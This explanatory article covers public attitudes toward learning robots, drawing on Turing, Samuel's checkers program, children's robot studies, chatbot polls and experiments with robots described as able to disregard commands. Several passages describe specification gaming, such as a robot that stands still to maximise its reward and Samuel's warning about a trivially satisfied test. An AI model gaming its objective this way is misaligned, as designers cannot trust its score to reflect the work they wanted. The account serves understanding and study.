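# Public attitudes toward robots that learn behaviour beyond their programming

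## What it means for a robot to learn beyond its programming

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a computer, though people also use the word for chatbots and other software without a body. For much of the history of computing, a person had to write the rules that determined what such a machine would do in each situation, which is called explicit programming. Makers now let many machines adjust a set of stored numbers, from data or by trial and error, and those numbers determine what the machine does. Behaviour produced this way is called learned behaviour, and it raises the familiar worry that a robot able to learn may one day act "beyond its programming".

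Someone who reports that a robot "went beyond its programming" may mean that its behaviour was unspecified (nobody wrote a rule for it), unforeseen (nobody expected it) or unwanted (it went against what the makers were trying to achieve). People can easily take the phrase to mean all three at once.

A machine's behaviour can be unspecified, unexpected or unwanted without being all three. If a heating engineer types 91 instead of 19, the boiler will follow its instructions exactly but do something unexpected and unwanted. A phone that has learned to recognise dogs in photographs does something its makers didn't specify but did expect and want. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner may know that some of its machines will suck up socks, which is unwanted but expected.

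### A robot nears a wall

A small wheeled robot might have a distance sensor, a bumper and two possible moves, driving forward and turning. In the programmed version, a person has written one line of code that makes the robot turn when an obstacle is less than 20 cm away. Anyone who reads that line can predict what the robot will do at 19 cm and at 21 cm, and can ask the programmer why she chose 20.

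The learned version has no such line. For the situation "close to a wall" the robot stores two numbers, one for each move, and each number is an estimate of how well that move pays. Both start at 0. When the robot tries a move it receives a reward r, a number that the designer has tied to events. Here driving forward ends in a collision and earns −1, while turning clear earns +0.2. The robot then updates the value of the move it has just tried:

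Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts it. If α = 0.5, Q moves halfway from its old value to the reward just received.

| Tries of each move | Value of driving forward (r = −1) | Value of turning (r = +0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 0.175 |

After n tries, a move's value is r(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so the two values approach −1 and 0.2 without reaching them. The designer then adds an instruction to pick the move with the higher value. The robot turns, although nobody programmed it specifically to turn.

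After one collision, the table gives driving forward a value of −0.5 and turning a value of 0. A robot that always picked the higher value would turn from then on and never have a second collision. To reach −0.75, it has to try the worse-looking move occasionally. Some of a learning robot's unpredictability is therefore deliberate. Designers usually make the robot choose at random some of the time, because one that never tries worse-looking moves can get stuck on the first tolerable move it finds.

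The engineer did not specify the learned turn, but she can predict it from the rewards, which she chose to produce it. Full Q-learning, the method the formula comes from, also adds to r a discounted estimate of the next situation's value, so that a robot can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A full-scale robot has cameras, joints and perhaps millions of stored numbers, where this one has two. Nobody can tell at a glance from that many numbers what the robot will do, and its behaviour is much harder to predict.

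### Paying for the wrong thing

Now suppose the designer simplifies the reward because she thinks the robot's priority should be to avoid hitting things. The robot earns 1 for every second without a collision and 0 for every second with one. It can also stand still, as a third move.

Standing still earns 1 every time, so its stored value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. Driving and turning also earn 1 in most seconds, but the robot sometimes clips a chair leg. If this happens one time in ten, those moves average 0.9, and each clip lowers their stored value again. No move can average more than 1, so by the end of training the robot stands still in the middle of the floor and gets the highest possible score.

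This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. (The objective, or reward, is the score that training pushes a learning system to raise.) Despite the word "gaming", no cunning is involved. The update formula raised the value of whatever was rewarded, just as it had at the wall. The designer wanted a robot that gets about the house without hitting things, but she specified only that it should not hit things. If she now adds a reward for moving the wheels, the robot may drive in small circles on open carpet.

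The parked robot is a poor example of a machine that has escaped its instructions. Nobody specified or wanted its behaviour, but it has fully followed its objective. Whether the designer foresaw the behaviour depends on how hard they thought about it beforehand. Anyone can foresee the problem when a robot has three moves and one score, but the designer of a more complex robot may discover the loophole only when the robot is already using it.

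### What people still write

It would be easy to read too much into "nobody wrote 'turn'". In the learned version people still wrote or chose:

- the learning rule, including the learning rate and how often the robot tries something at random;
- the objective, that is, which events pay and how much;
- the data or practice, such as which rooms the robot drives around in and for how long;
- the range of things the robot can sense and do. A robot that can only drive, turn and stand still will never learn to open a window.

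Training then produced the stored values, which produced the behaviour. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, made the same distinction in a 1962 essay that *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021) quotes. In his account, people set up an automatic test of how well the current weights (the stored values) perform and provide a mechanism that changes the weights to improve the result. Samuel wrote that the procedure could then run entirely automatically.

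An inspector therefore gets less information from the learned robot's code than from the programmed robot's. The programmed robot's code contains the 20 cm rule, while the learned robot's contains an update formula and a list of rewards. To find out about the learned robot's turn, she has to look at the two stored numbers or put the robot in front of a wall.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

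The argument over whether a machine can exceed its instructions is older than any working computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many branches of mathematics, the engine does a subtraction and then follows one of two courses, depending on whether the answer is zero. As with the 20 cm rule, the next step depends on circumstances, but a person has written every possible next step in advance.

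Alan Turing (1950) restated Lovelace's view as the claim that a machine "can only do what we tell it to do". The word "only" was his addition, although the rest of her passage suggests the same limit. He was answering objections to his imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed questions and answers. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, a British pioneer of computing, that Lovelace had described the machines she had evidence about, but had not shown that later machines could not learn.

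Turing's answer has two parts, which bear on different meanings of "beyond its programming". One part is about surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, mostly because his hurried predictions of what they would do were wrong. He argued that it is a fallacy to suppose that a person who knows a fact immediately knows all of its consequences. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took in one sixteen-figure number and gave back another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. The program learned nothing and a person had specified all of it, yet an observer could not predict its output.

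Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise*, thinks Turing's reply to Lovelace is "a bit quick". People call an event surprising when they merely failed to anticipate it, or when it makes them rethink the world or their own place in it. Turing's slips of arithmetic are surprises of the first, everyday kind, while Lovelace's remark about originating something points to the second, deeper kind. Delacroix seems right about this, and Turing himself did not expect to silence his critic. But she also rejects an assumption she finds in Lovelace's objection, that real autonomy requires starting from scratch. People form their norms out of norms they already have, and Delacroix compares this with computers that learn from their environment by reinforcement, as the robot at the wall does.

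In the other part of his answer, Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be much simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make those shortly before it more likely to. He added that these definitions of reward and punishment don't assume that the machine has feelings. The wall robot's formula is one way to express them in arithmetic. Turing had tried something similar and taught a machine "a few things", but he thought his method too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a success. He also recommended including a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher and there are probably many satisfactory answers to find by chance.

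Turing then asked how a machine's rules can change if its program is supposed to lay down how it will react whatever happens to it. This question still confuses discussions of learning robots. He answered that the rules which change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he compared them to what goes on under the Constitution of the United States. In the wall robot, the update formula is like the constitution, and the values −0.75 and 0.15 are like ordinary legislation. Whether a learning robot goes beyond its programming therefore depends on what "programming" covers. If it includes the formula, no robot ever does, short of a hardware fault. Every robot that learns does so, however dull and obedient its behaviour, if "programming" means only the rules that map situations to actions.

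Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim was to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a checkers program, written for the IBM 704 computer, that improved with practice. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored each resulting position and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program.

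The program calculated the score by measuring features of the position, such as the number of kings on central squares, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features. The program chose which 16 to use at any one time and set the size and sign of their weights. The sign determined whether a feature counted as good or bad.

Nobody told the program which weights were right, so Samuel had it check its scores against each other. It compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score it got later by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, and features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. For each feature, the program kept a running record C of how well the feature's sign agreed with the sign of that difference. Each new observation, +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement,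 changed C by (±1 − C)/N. This is the wall robot's formula with 1/N in place of α. Samuel started N at 16 and never let it go above 256, so each new observation counted for much less than it would for a robot with α = 0.5.

The program learned unevenly in its first series of 28 practice games. Samuel called its play in the first seven games "extremely poor". At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program later in the series called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. Samuel then revised the procedure and ran a second series, which was steadier. After 13 or 14 games, the program's adjustments showed that many features had started with the wrong sign. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the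 weight on kings in the centre was plus 2¹⁶, and the heaviest weight, on a combination of mobility and control of the centre, was minus 2¹⁸.

No person chose those numbers, and Samuel doubted that anyone could have chosen them well, because he had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use. The program's skills were also uneven in a way that a human teacher would not have planned. It played a good middle game but opened weakly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

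Samuel's best-known claim is that a computer can learn to play a better game of checkers than the person who programmed it, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. That refutes the popular belief that a machine can never outdo its maker at the task the maker gave it. But the program probably wasn't as good as its reputation. Samuel had demonstrated it on television in February 1956, and *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a page on a personal website, reports that IBM's stock rose 15 points overnight. A player named Nealey, who lost a game to the program, wrote that it had played a perfect ending. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his praise but disagrees with most of it.

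Samuel set the program's objective himself throughout. The learning procedure could not change one term in the score, the advantage in pieces, because that term defined the aim of the game. Samuel noted that if the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He also saw that the program could satisfy its test without playing well. The test rewarded scores that agreed with later scores, and the easiest way to get perfect agreement is to score something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Requiring the piece-advantage term prevented this. Samuel's footnote on the problem describes a risk of specification gaming in one of the first learning programs ever built.

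Samuel did not think this gave the program a mind of its own. In a 1960 dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

### The definition that Samuel may never have written

*What is machine learning*, a lesson in an online course, introduces the subject with a definition under Samuel's name, which describes machine learning as the study of how to make computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". An annotation beside the online copy of his checkers paper at Fermat's Library, a site where readers comment on scientific papers, puts the same words in quotation marks and dates them to 1959.

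The attribution is doubtful. According to *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the sentence does not appear verbatim in the 1959 paper and is a widely cited paraphrase. Koza, a computer scientist known for genetic programming (a method that breeds programs by repeated selection), used a different version in a tutorial. He asked how computers can learn to solve problems "without being explicitly programmed" and labelled the question "attributed to" Samuel. The wording seems more likely to be a paraphrase that people began to treat as a quotation than a direct quotation, because it varies between a question and a definition and careful users hedge its attribution. It is unclear who first wrote it.

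The 1959 paper contains a more modest version of the popular definition. Samuel wrote that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". According to his appendix, basic play took about 1,100 instructions and the learning procedure that adjusted the weights took another 650, and people wrote all of them. The popular definition is true if "explicitly programmed" refers to the rules that map positions to moves, but not if it means that nobody programmed anything. How lay people actually understand it is a separate question.

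### Trained once, or still learning

So far the robot at the wall has learned and then acted, but it matters a great deal whether the learning stops. Samuel's program practised by playing against itself as two opponents, which he named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha did well enough, a copy of its weights replaced Beta's. To measure progress, Samuel sometimes switched the learning off and had Alpha play through games from books, to compare its choices with the moves that masters recommended.

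A system like Beta shows learned behaviour but is no longer learning. If the maker freezes the wall robot's values at −0.75 for driving forward and 0.15 for turning, it will keep turning at every wall. Its behaviour will not drift with further experience, though it may still do something unforeseen in a room unlike any it practised in.

If learning is left on, the same robot's behaviour can drift. Suppose its new owner has a cluttered hallway where turning away from the wall means hitting a shoe rack, which scores −1 each time. The value of turning drops from 0.15 to −0.425, then to −0.7125, then to about −0.856. That is lower than −0.75, the value of driving at the wall, so after three bad turns the robot goes back to driving at the wall. It no longer behaves as it did when the maker tested it in the factory. Turing made the general point in 1950 that what a machine learns cannot be completely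 certain, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

In a middle arrangement, the maker gathers recordings from many machines, trains a new set of values at its own premises and sends them out as a software update. The robot then behaves differently, which can look just like continuing learning, although the robot did not adjust itself. Developers of large neural networks (systems whose behaviour depends on very many weights) commonly work this way and keep the weights fixed between releases. A household or humanoid robot that runs on such a network can work the same way. A vacuum cleaner advertised with the line "It learns your home" may involve even less learning. Its stored floor plan changes where it goes, but a programmer may have written the rules for using the plan. An owner cannot tell which kind of robot they have by watching it, because the difference depends on what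 changes inside the robot between updates.

### How researchers measure attitudes to such machines

Evidence about public attitudes toward robots that learn comes mainly from three kinds of study. Pollsters put the same questions to a sample of the public and report the share who give each answer. Psychologists often use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more negative attitudes. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description to read (for example, of a robot that follows written rules or one that learns) and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the descriptions. Researchers often report the size of such a difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard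 deviation. If one group averages 3.4 on a five-point scale of fear, the other averages 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and gives the strength of association between two measures, such as hours of robot films watched and NARS score. An r above zero would not show that the films cause the attitude, since people who already dislike robots might seek out such films. Results from all three kinds of study also depend a good deal on which machine the researchers name, because a person asked about "robots" may be thinking of a factory arm, a humanoid or a chatbot.

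## How lay people explain what a machine does

Someone who sees a robot turn away from a wall might say "it was programmed to" or "it wants to". The first is an engineering explanation, which refers to a rule someone wrote and the parts that carry it out. The second is a psychological explanation, which refers to a goal inside the robot, much as people explain each other's behaviour. Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it “want” or “was it programmed to...”?*, take this distinction from the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the psychologist Edith Ackermann. Ackermann thought that people typically take the engineering view when building or programming a machine, and that lay people and children commonly take the psychological one.

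Neither explanation fits well when the robot learned to turn. Nobody wrote a rule for turning, and a robot can learn without wanting anything, through a formula that raises and lowers stored values. People who have only these two explanations will probably stretch one of them to cover learning, so it helps to know what leads them to choose one over the other.

### Six children and a Lego robot

Levy and Mioduser studied three boys and three girls, aged about five or six, at a school in Israel. Each child had five sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, about a week apart. The robot was a small Lego vehicle with light and touch sensors. Its behaviour depended on what it sensed, but it followed fixed rules and did not learn. In some tasks the children watched the robot and explained what it was doing. In others they programmed it by dragging icons for conditions and actions into a grid on a screen.

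The tasks got harder as the researchers added rules. At first the robot followed a flashlight out of a dark cave, which takes one condition and one action (if there is light, go forward). Next it circled a white sheet of paper on a dark rug, going forward when it sensed light and turning when it sensed dark. The last two tasks had two rules each, and putting a hat on the robot pressed its touch sensor and changed what it did.

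The researchers sorted the children's descriptions into technological ones (about sensors, actions and the program), psychological ones (about wants, knowledge and feelings) and combinations. These are the counts for robots the children had watched, before the interviewer asked about specific details:

| What the robot did | Technological | Psychological | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a flashlight out of a cave | 3 | 1 | 1 |
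| Circled a sheet of paper | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Flashed on dark spots, turned when wearing a hat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Crossed a checkerboard, with and without a hat | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the children talked about the mechanism when they explained how the robot responded to the flashlight. A boy called Ron said, "He sensed the light." When the robot circled the paper, every child gave an explanation that was at least partly psychological. A girl called Naomi said that the robot did not know what the white was, and that it "doesn't want to see the rug".

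Levy and Mioduser think the children knew that the robot was a machine. In their view, children of this age can work out a rule with one condition and one action unaided, but when there is more to keep track of, they explain the robot by what it wants. "It wants to stay on the white" combines two instructions in one short statement. It also describes something true about the robot, which predictably returned to the edge of the paper even though its next step was hard to predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them.

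In the table, purely psychological descriptions peaked in the second task and then fell, which Levy and Mioduser attribute to the children's growing experience of programming. Each row covers only five or six children, so one child talking more than usual could change the pattern, and the researchers themselves warn readers not to rely on the numbers. The researchers' wording may also have encouraged talk of feelings, since one task was to teach the robot "to be afraid of the flashlight".

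Specific questions had a much clearer effect. When the interviewer asked about a detail the child had left out, such as what the robot did on the rug, 19 of 22 descriptions were purely technological and none was purely psychological. Naomi answered that the robot turned when it got to the rug, so she had noticed the mechanism, but she then added that it turned so that it wouldn't see the rug. Asking what the robot did naturally invites a description of its actions, and Naomi's quick return to motives suggests that the prompt changed what she talked about more than what she believed.

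One child said that a robot kept turning when it had something heavy on its head, and that with nothing on its head "he goes wherever he wants". Although this sounds like a belief in free will, the child was describing driving in a straight line, and had just explained, correctly, that the robot didn't turn at all without the weight. An adult who says that a chatbot "wanted" to change the subject may also be describing only what it did.

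### What building the rules changed

A girl called Mali had programmed a robot to retreat from a flashlight. A week later, she watched a different robot, which she had not programmed, on the paper. She said that it ran away from the rug, and added that it was as if the rug were "the dark" and the page "the light". She was explaining its behaviour with the light sensor's categories, which she had taken from the robot she programmed.

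Mioduser and Levy (2010), in *Making Sense by Building Sense*, compared how the same six children explained robots they had watched and robots they had programmed. As the tasks became harder, the children used more psychological or combined explanations for the robots they had watched and more technological ones for the robots they had programmed. The researchers also checked whether a child stated a general rule, such as that the robot moves away when it runs into something, or only narrated events. In the hardest tasks, the share giving a general rule was 14% for the robot they had watched and 83% for the robot they had programmed.

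The children built programs with four pairs of conditions and actions, needing an adult's help on the hardest, but they mentioned about two pairs when they described these programs. So even a person who has just written all of a machine's rules may give a simplified account of them.

Each child watched a robot before programming one, so Mioduser and Levy could not rule out that the children had learned more by the time they did the programming. To address this, Spektor-Precel and Mioduser (2015), in *5-7 Year Old Children's Conceptions of Behaving Artifacts*, randomly divided 24 children into builders, who programmed a robot, and observers, who watched one that an experimenter had programmed out of their sight. The children answered questions about people's minds and about robots before and after these activities. One question described a boy who sets his robot to go forward and finds that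 it goes backward. To answer correctly, a child had to attribute this to the settings or the program, not to the robot's wishes.

Both builders and observers did better on the robot questions afterwards. Builders may have gained more than observers on questions about how one robot's behaviour depends on another's, but not on the simpler ones. The study had no comparison group of children who spent the time without robots, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the questions. Children again mixed technological and psychological language when the tasks were harder, and observers did so more than builders. That last finding rests on four children, with one builder and one observer in each of two age groups.

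The two studies suggest that writing a machine's rules makes children more likely to explain its behaviour by saying "it was programmed to", but the evidence is thin. Losing the psychological language may not be progress, either. Ackermann argued that fully understanding such a machine requires both the psychological and the technological view, and Mioduser and Levy noticed that the three children who had combined them when watching mostly stopped doing so when they described their own programs. Spektor-Precel and Mioduser also found that children with a technological view could see the robot either as obeying whoever controls it or as making decisions based on its surroundings. A child can therefore say that a robot "decides" without thinking that it has wishes.

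### Turkle and the comfort of "only what it's programmed to do"

Sherry Turkle collected similar arguments in *The Second Self* (1984), her study of how people think about computers. Levy and Mioduser retell one about Speak & Spell, a toy that says a word and asks a child to type it. Lucy, aged five, was sure the toy was alive. Her brother Adam, aged eight, said it talked but wasn't "really thinking of what it's saying". Lucy replied that nobody can talk without thinking, which is why babies can't talk. Her argument looks stronger for a chatbot that answers in whole paragraphs, though Adam's reply would be the same.

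Turkle found that adults often reassured themselves that computers do only what people program them to do, a point Lovelace had made about the Analytical Engine. On this view, if a program plays good chess, the cleverness belongs to the programmer, and the machine doesn't threaten anyone's idea of what makes people special. Turkle also described a "romantic reaction" in which people who saw computers as logical and bound by rules came to define themselves by what computers seemed to lack, such as feeling and spontaneity.

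The comfort depended on somebody having written the rules. In later essays, including *Artificial Intelligence and Psychoanalysis* (1988) and *Romantic Reactions* (1991), Turkle considered the return to neural networks in the 1980s. Researchers described these systems as learning from experience, with behaviour that emerged from many simple units and that no programmer had spelled out. This made it harder to say that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. People could still say that it does only what people trained it to do, but this is less reassuring, because training can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted, such as the parked robot's.

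Turkle's interviews and observations can show how people reason, but not how many people reason that way. She was also writing when few people had used a neural network. Her account suggests that the old comfort would have faded now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that run on neural networks. Recent polls suggest that many people can still take that comfort because they don't know that the machines learned.

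### What adults think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults, weighting the results to represent the country. Mishra (2026) analysed their public data in *How do people think AI works?*. Of those polled, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, and 5% thought that they control robots.

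Far fewer knew what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The pollsters offered four answers:

- 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database;
- 28% chose guessing which words should come next from patterns it had learned, the answer that counted as correct;
- 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses;
- 6% chose a person in the background writing each answer.

Picking at random among four answers would give 25% correct, so 28% is a poor result. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The institute treated the question as a side note that "didn't lead to a larger conclusion". A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, ghost-in-the-weights, quoted this passage and found the result surprising and worrying. Mishra was worried too, because people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts are likely to trust it too much.

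The database answer is less wrong than the scoring makes it look. Many chatbots can search the web before they reply, and some respondents may have had this in mind. Someone could also believe that a chatbot learned from a lot of text and then stored it all in a database. The 45% who chose it misunderstood how a chatbot produces an answer, but they didn't necessarily think that people had programmed it rule by rule.

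Another question in the poll tests this better. Asked how AI systems learned to write, 39% chose the most accurate answer, that they read huge amounts of text. A third (33%) said that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions, so 56% in total chose an answer in which people wrote the rules or the replies. The 23% were partly right, since developers do pay people to write sample answers for training, but the 33% were describing explicit programming. Older respondents tended to choose the answer about programmers, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly. This makes sense if people explain new machines by the ones they grew up with.

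People may not notice the gaps in their knowledge of AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of 5,154 US adults surveyed online in July 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48% on average, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Daily AI users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Ognyanova, who worked on the survey, concluded that using AI raises confidence faster than knowledge. That may be right, but confident people may also be more inclined to use AI every day.

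An earlier British survey shows how much people's ideas of AI can vary. *"Scary Robots"* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked a nationally representative sample what AI was. Only 42% gave a plausible definition, and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey also asked for reactions to eight common stories about what AI might do. Four were hopes that AI would extend life, free people from work, gratify their desires or give them power over others. The other four were the corresponding fears that AI would cost people their humanity, make them obsolete, alienate them from one another or rise up against them.

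Only two of the eight stories, those about longer life and easier life, caused more excitement than concern. People knew the stories about automation best, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed. These results are from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the British public thinks now.

### The Lovelace effect

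Being impressed by what a machine makes is different from knowing how it works. In *The Lovelace effect* (2022), Natale and Henrickson use the title phrase for situations in which people perceive a computer's behaviour as original or creative. They contrast this effect, which concerns how people see machines, with Lovelace's objection, which concerns what machines can do.

Natale and Henrickson's main example is AICAN, a system that produces pictures after training on images of paintings. They argue that its technical workings only partly explain why people see its pictures as creative. The setting also matters. Viewers may be more likely to look for originality in a picture when it hangs in a gallery, next to a text that describes the system as an artist, than when they see it in a folder of test results.

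The Lovelace effect is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine has learned. A fully specified program can baffle people, as Turing pointed out, and nobody would find the robot's learned turn at the wall original. Calling a picture original also does not mean that the machine wanted to paint it, although a viewer who has accepted the word "artist" might naturally assume that it did. Natale and Henrickson developed the idea from a case study and did not measure how many people make that assumption.

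### Do people make two opposite errors?

Together, these findings might suggest that people misunderstand learning machines in two opposite ways. On this reading, some people do not realise that the machine learned and suppose that programmers wrote its rules. Others understand that nobody wrote the rules and conclude that the machine acts of its own free will.

There is reasonable evidence for the first error, at least about chatbots. A third of the adults in the Searchlight poll said that programmers had written rules. Evidence for the second is weaker. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% of 353 US adults surveyed in September 2025 said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% said it probably or definitely did not, and 16% weren't sure. The margin of error was 6.8 percentage points. Saying that an assistant has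 intentions is also a much weaker claim than saying it has free will. A respondent might mean only that the assistant is trying to be helpful, or might be thinking of its maker's intentions.

None of these studies measured both errors in the same people. Levy and Mioduser heard both kinds of explanation from the same children, but the robot followed rules that a person had written. The children could not make the first error because "It was programmed to" was the correct answer.

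Separate polls on two beliefs cannot show how many people hold both. Suppose that in a single population 33% believed that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules and 37% believed that it had intentions. The share who believed both could be anything from zero to 33%. If the two beliefs were unrelated, it would be about 12% (0.33 × 0.37). A share well below 12% would suggest that the errors are opposites, and a share well above it would suggest that they go together.

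Mali had programmed a robot herself, yet a week later she said that a similar one was running away from a rug. Someone might well believe that programmers wrote every rule in a chatbot and still feel that it has a will of its own, especially if the rules seem too complicated to follow. On Levy and Mioduser's account, complexity leads people to say that a machine wants things, whether or not it has learned anything.

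The Searchlight data would allow a rough check. When asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, a term for making things up, 21% of respondents chose "creates images in its mind". The data could show whether these respondents also thought that programmers wrote the rules, though some were probably just guessing at an unfamiliar word. A better test would be a vignette experiment that compared a programmed robot with a learning one and asked every participant both where the robot's behaviour came from and whether the robot could have chosen to do otherwise.

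## Why machines that act on their own feel threatening

Someone who believes that a machine has a will of its own may also be afraid of it. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this fear, and together they form a chain:

1. A person watches or reads about a machine acting independently.
2. She concludes that it sets its own course. Researchers call this perceived autonomy, and it depends on what she believes, whatever the machine is really doing.
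3. She feels that people can't control the machine.
4. She feels threatened.
5. She comes to dislike robots in general, or to want laws against them.

If a robot vacuum cleaner starts up at three in the morning, a house guest might go through all five steps, while an owner who remembers setting the timer wrong would stop at the first.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain by randomly assigning people to see or read about different machines. None of the experiments described here tests the whole chain, and the step about lost control has the least evidence.

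### Two kinds of threat

The idea of threat in this research comes from studies of conflict between human groups. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to people's safety, jobs or resources. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured each with five statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One realistic-threat statement was that robots "pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing" in the long run, and one identity-threat statement was that advances in robotics threaten human uniqueness. The researchers adapted the statements from questionnaires about ethnic and national groups, replacing the outside group with robots.

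People also raise both worries without being prompted by a questionnaire. Ferrari and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of comments by 900 Japanese respondents who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would damage human relationships and identity.

The two kinds of threat tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.65 in the 2016 data. Realistic threat is also a broad category, since a factory arm that follows fixed rules can take a welder's job. A high score could therefore mean that someone fears a robot out of control, or that they fear losing their job to one that follows instructions.

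### Robots that can ignore commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether people feel more threatened by robots they perceive as autonomous. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing tasks. The researchers presented the robots to one group as autonomous and "capable of disregarding human commands", and to the other as non-autonomous and "only capable of following human commands". According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of robot security research, 176 people took part through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

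Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater threat to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

The researchers then used a method called mediation analysis to test whether threat explained the difference in attitudes. In an invented example, if the autonomous video raised perceived threat by 0.5 points, and each extra point of threat went with 0.4 points more dislike among people who saw the same video, threat would account for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of the difference in dislike between the groups. If the whole difference was 0.3 points, threat would account for two-thirds of it. Złotowski and colleagues found that both kinds of threat accounted for part of the effect on attitudes and on opposition to research, and that realistic threat often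 accounted for more.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the video made people feel more threatened. It is weaker evidence that feeling threatened made them dislike robots, because the researchers did not randomly assign how threatened people felt. Participants who came to dislike the robots while watching might then have agreed with anything bad about robots, including that they threaten jobs, and this would produce the same result in the mediation analysis.

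The experiment also can't separate reactions to independence from reactions to disobedience, because a robot described as able to disregard commands has both traits. Few people would mind a vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route, but they might object to one that keeps going when its owner tells it to stop. Reactions may differ again if a robot disobeys in order to help someone. Participants might even have thought that a robot that ignores commands was faulty. Grundke's doctoral dissertation reports two online experiments, with 559 and 396 participants, in which people watched videos of a human harming a robot. Their aversion to the robot came from its apparent incompetence and failure, not from the mental abilities that the experiments had varied.

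### Does lost control explain the threat?

The title *Can we control it?* suggests that people fear autonomous robots because they feel they have lost control of them. This is plausible, but the abstract lists only threats, attitudes and support for research as things the researchers examined, not how much control people felt they had. Researchers would have to ask people about this to find out whether control matters.

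In a small Austrian experiment in February 2020, participants watched a video of an employee and a robot arm assembling a mixer, and imagined that they were the employee. In one version, the employee decided the order of the steps and the robot waited for commands. In the other, the robot decided the order and told the employee what to do, although the employee could veto its decisions. The researchers recruited 102 people through personal contacts and analysed the answers of 92.

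Participants who thought the robot was acting more on its own felt less in control (r = −0.42). This fits the chain, but the effect on attitudes appeared on only one of two questionnaires. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three parts of the NARS, a questionnaire about attitudes to robots. Uneasiness about interacting with robots, scored from 1 to 5 like the other parts, averaged 2.10 in the group that saw the robot in charge and 1.86 in the other. The groups did differ on the second questionnaire, which asked about qualities of the robot such as friendliness, usefulness and safety. On its scale from 1 to 8, where higher scores are less favourable, the group that saw the robot in charge averaged 3.37 and the other group 2.88.

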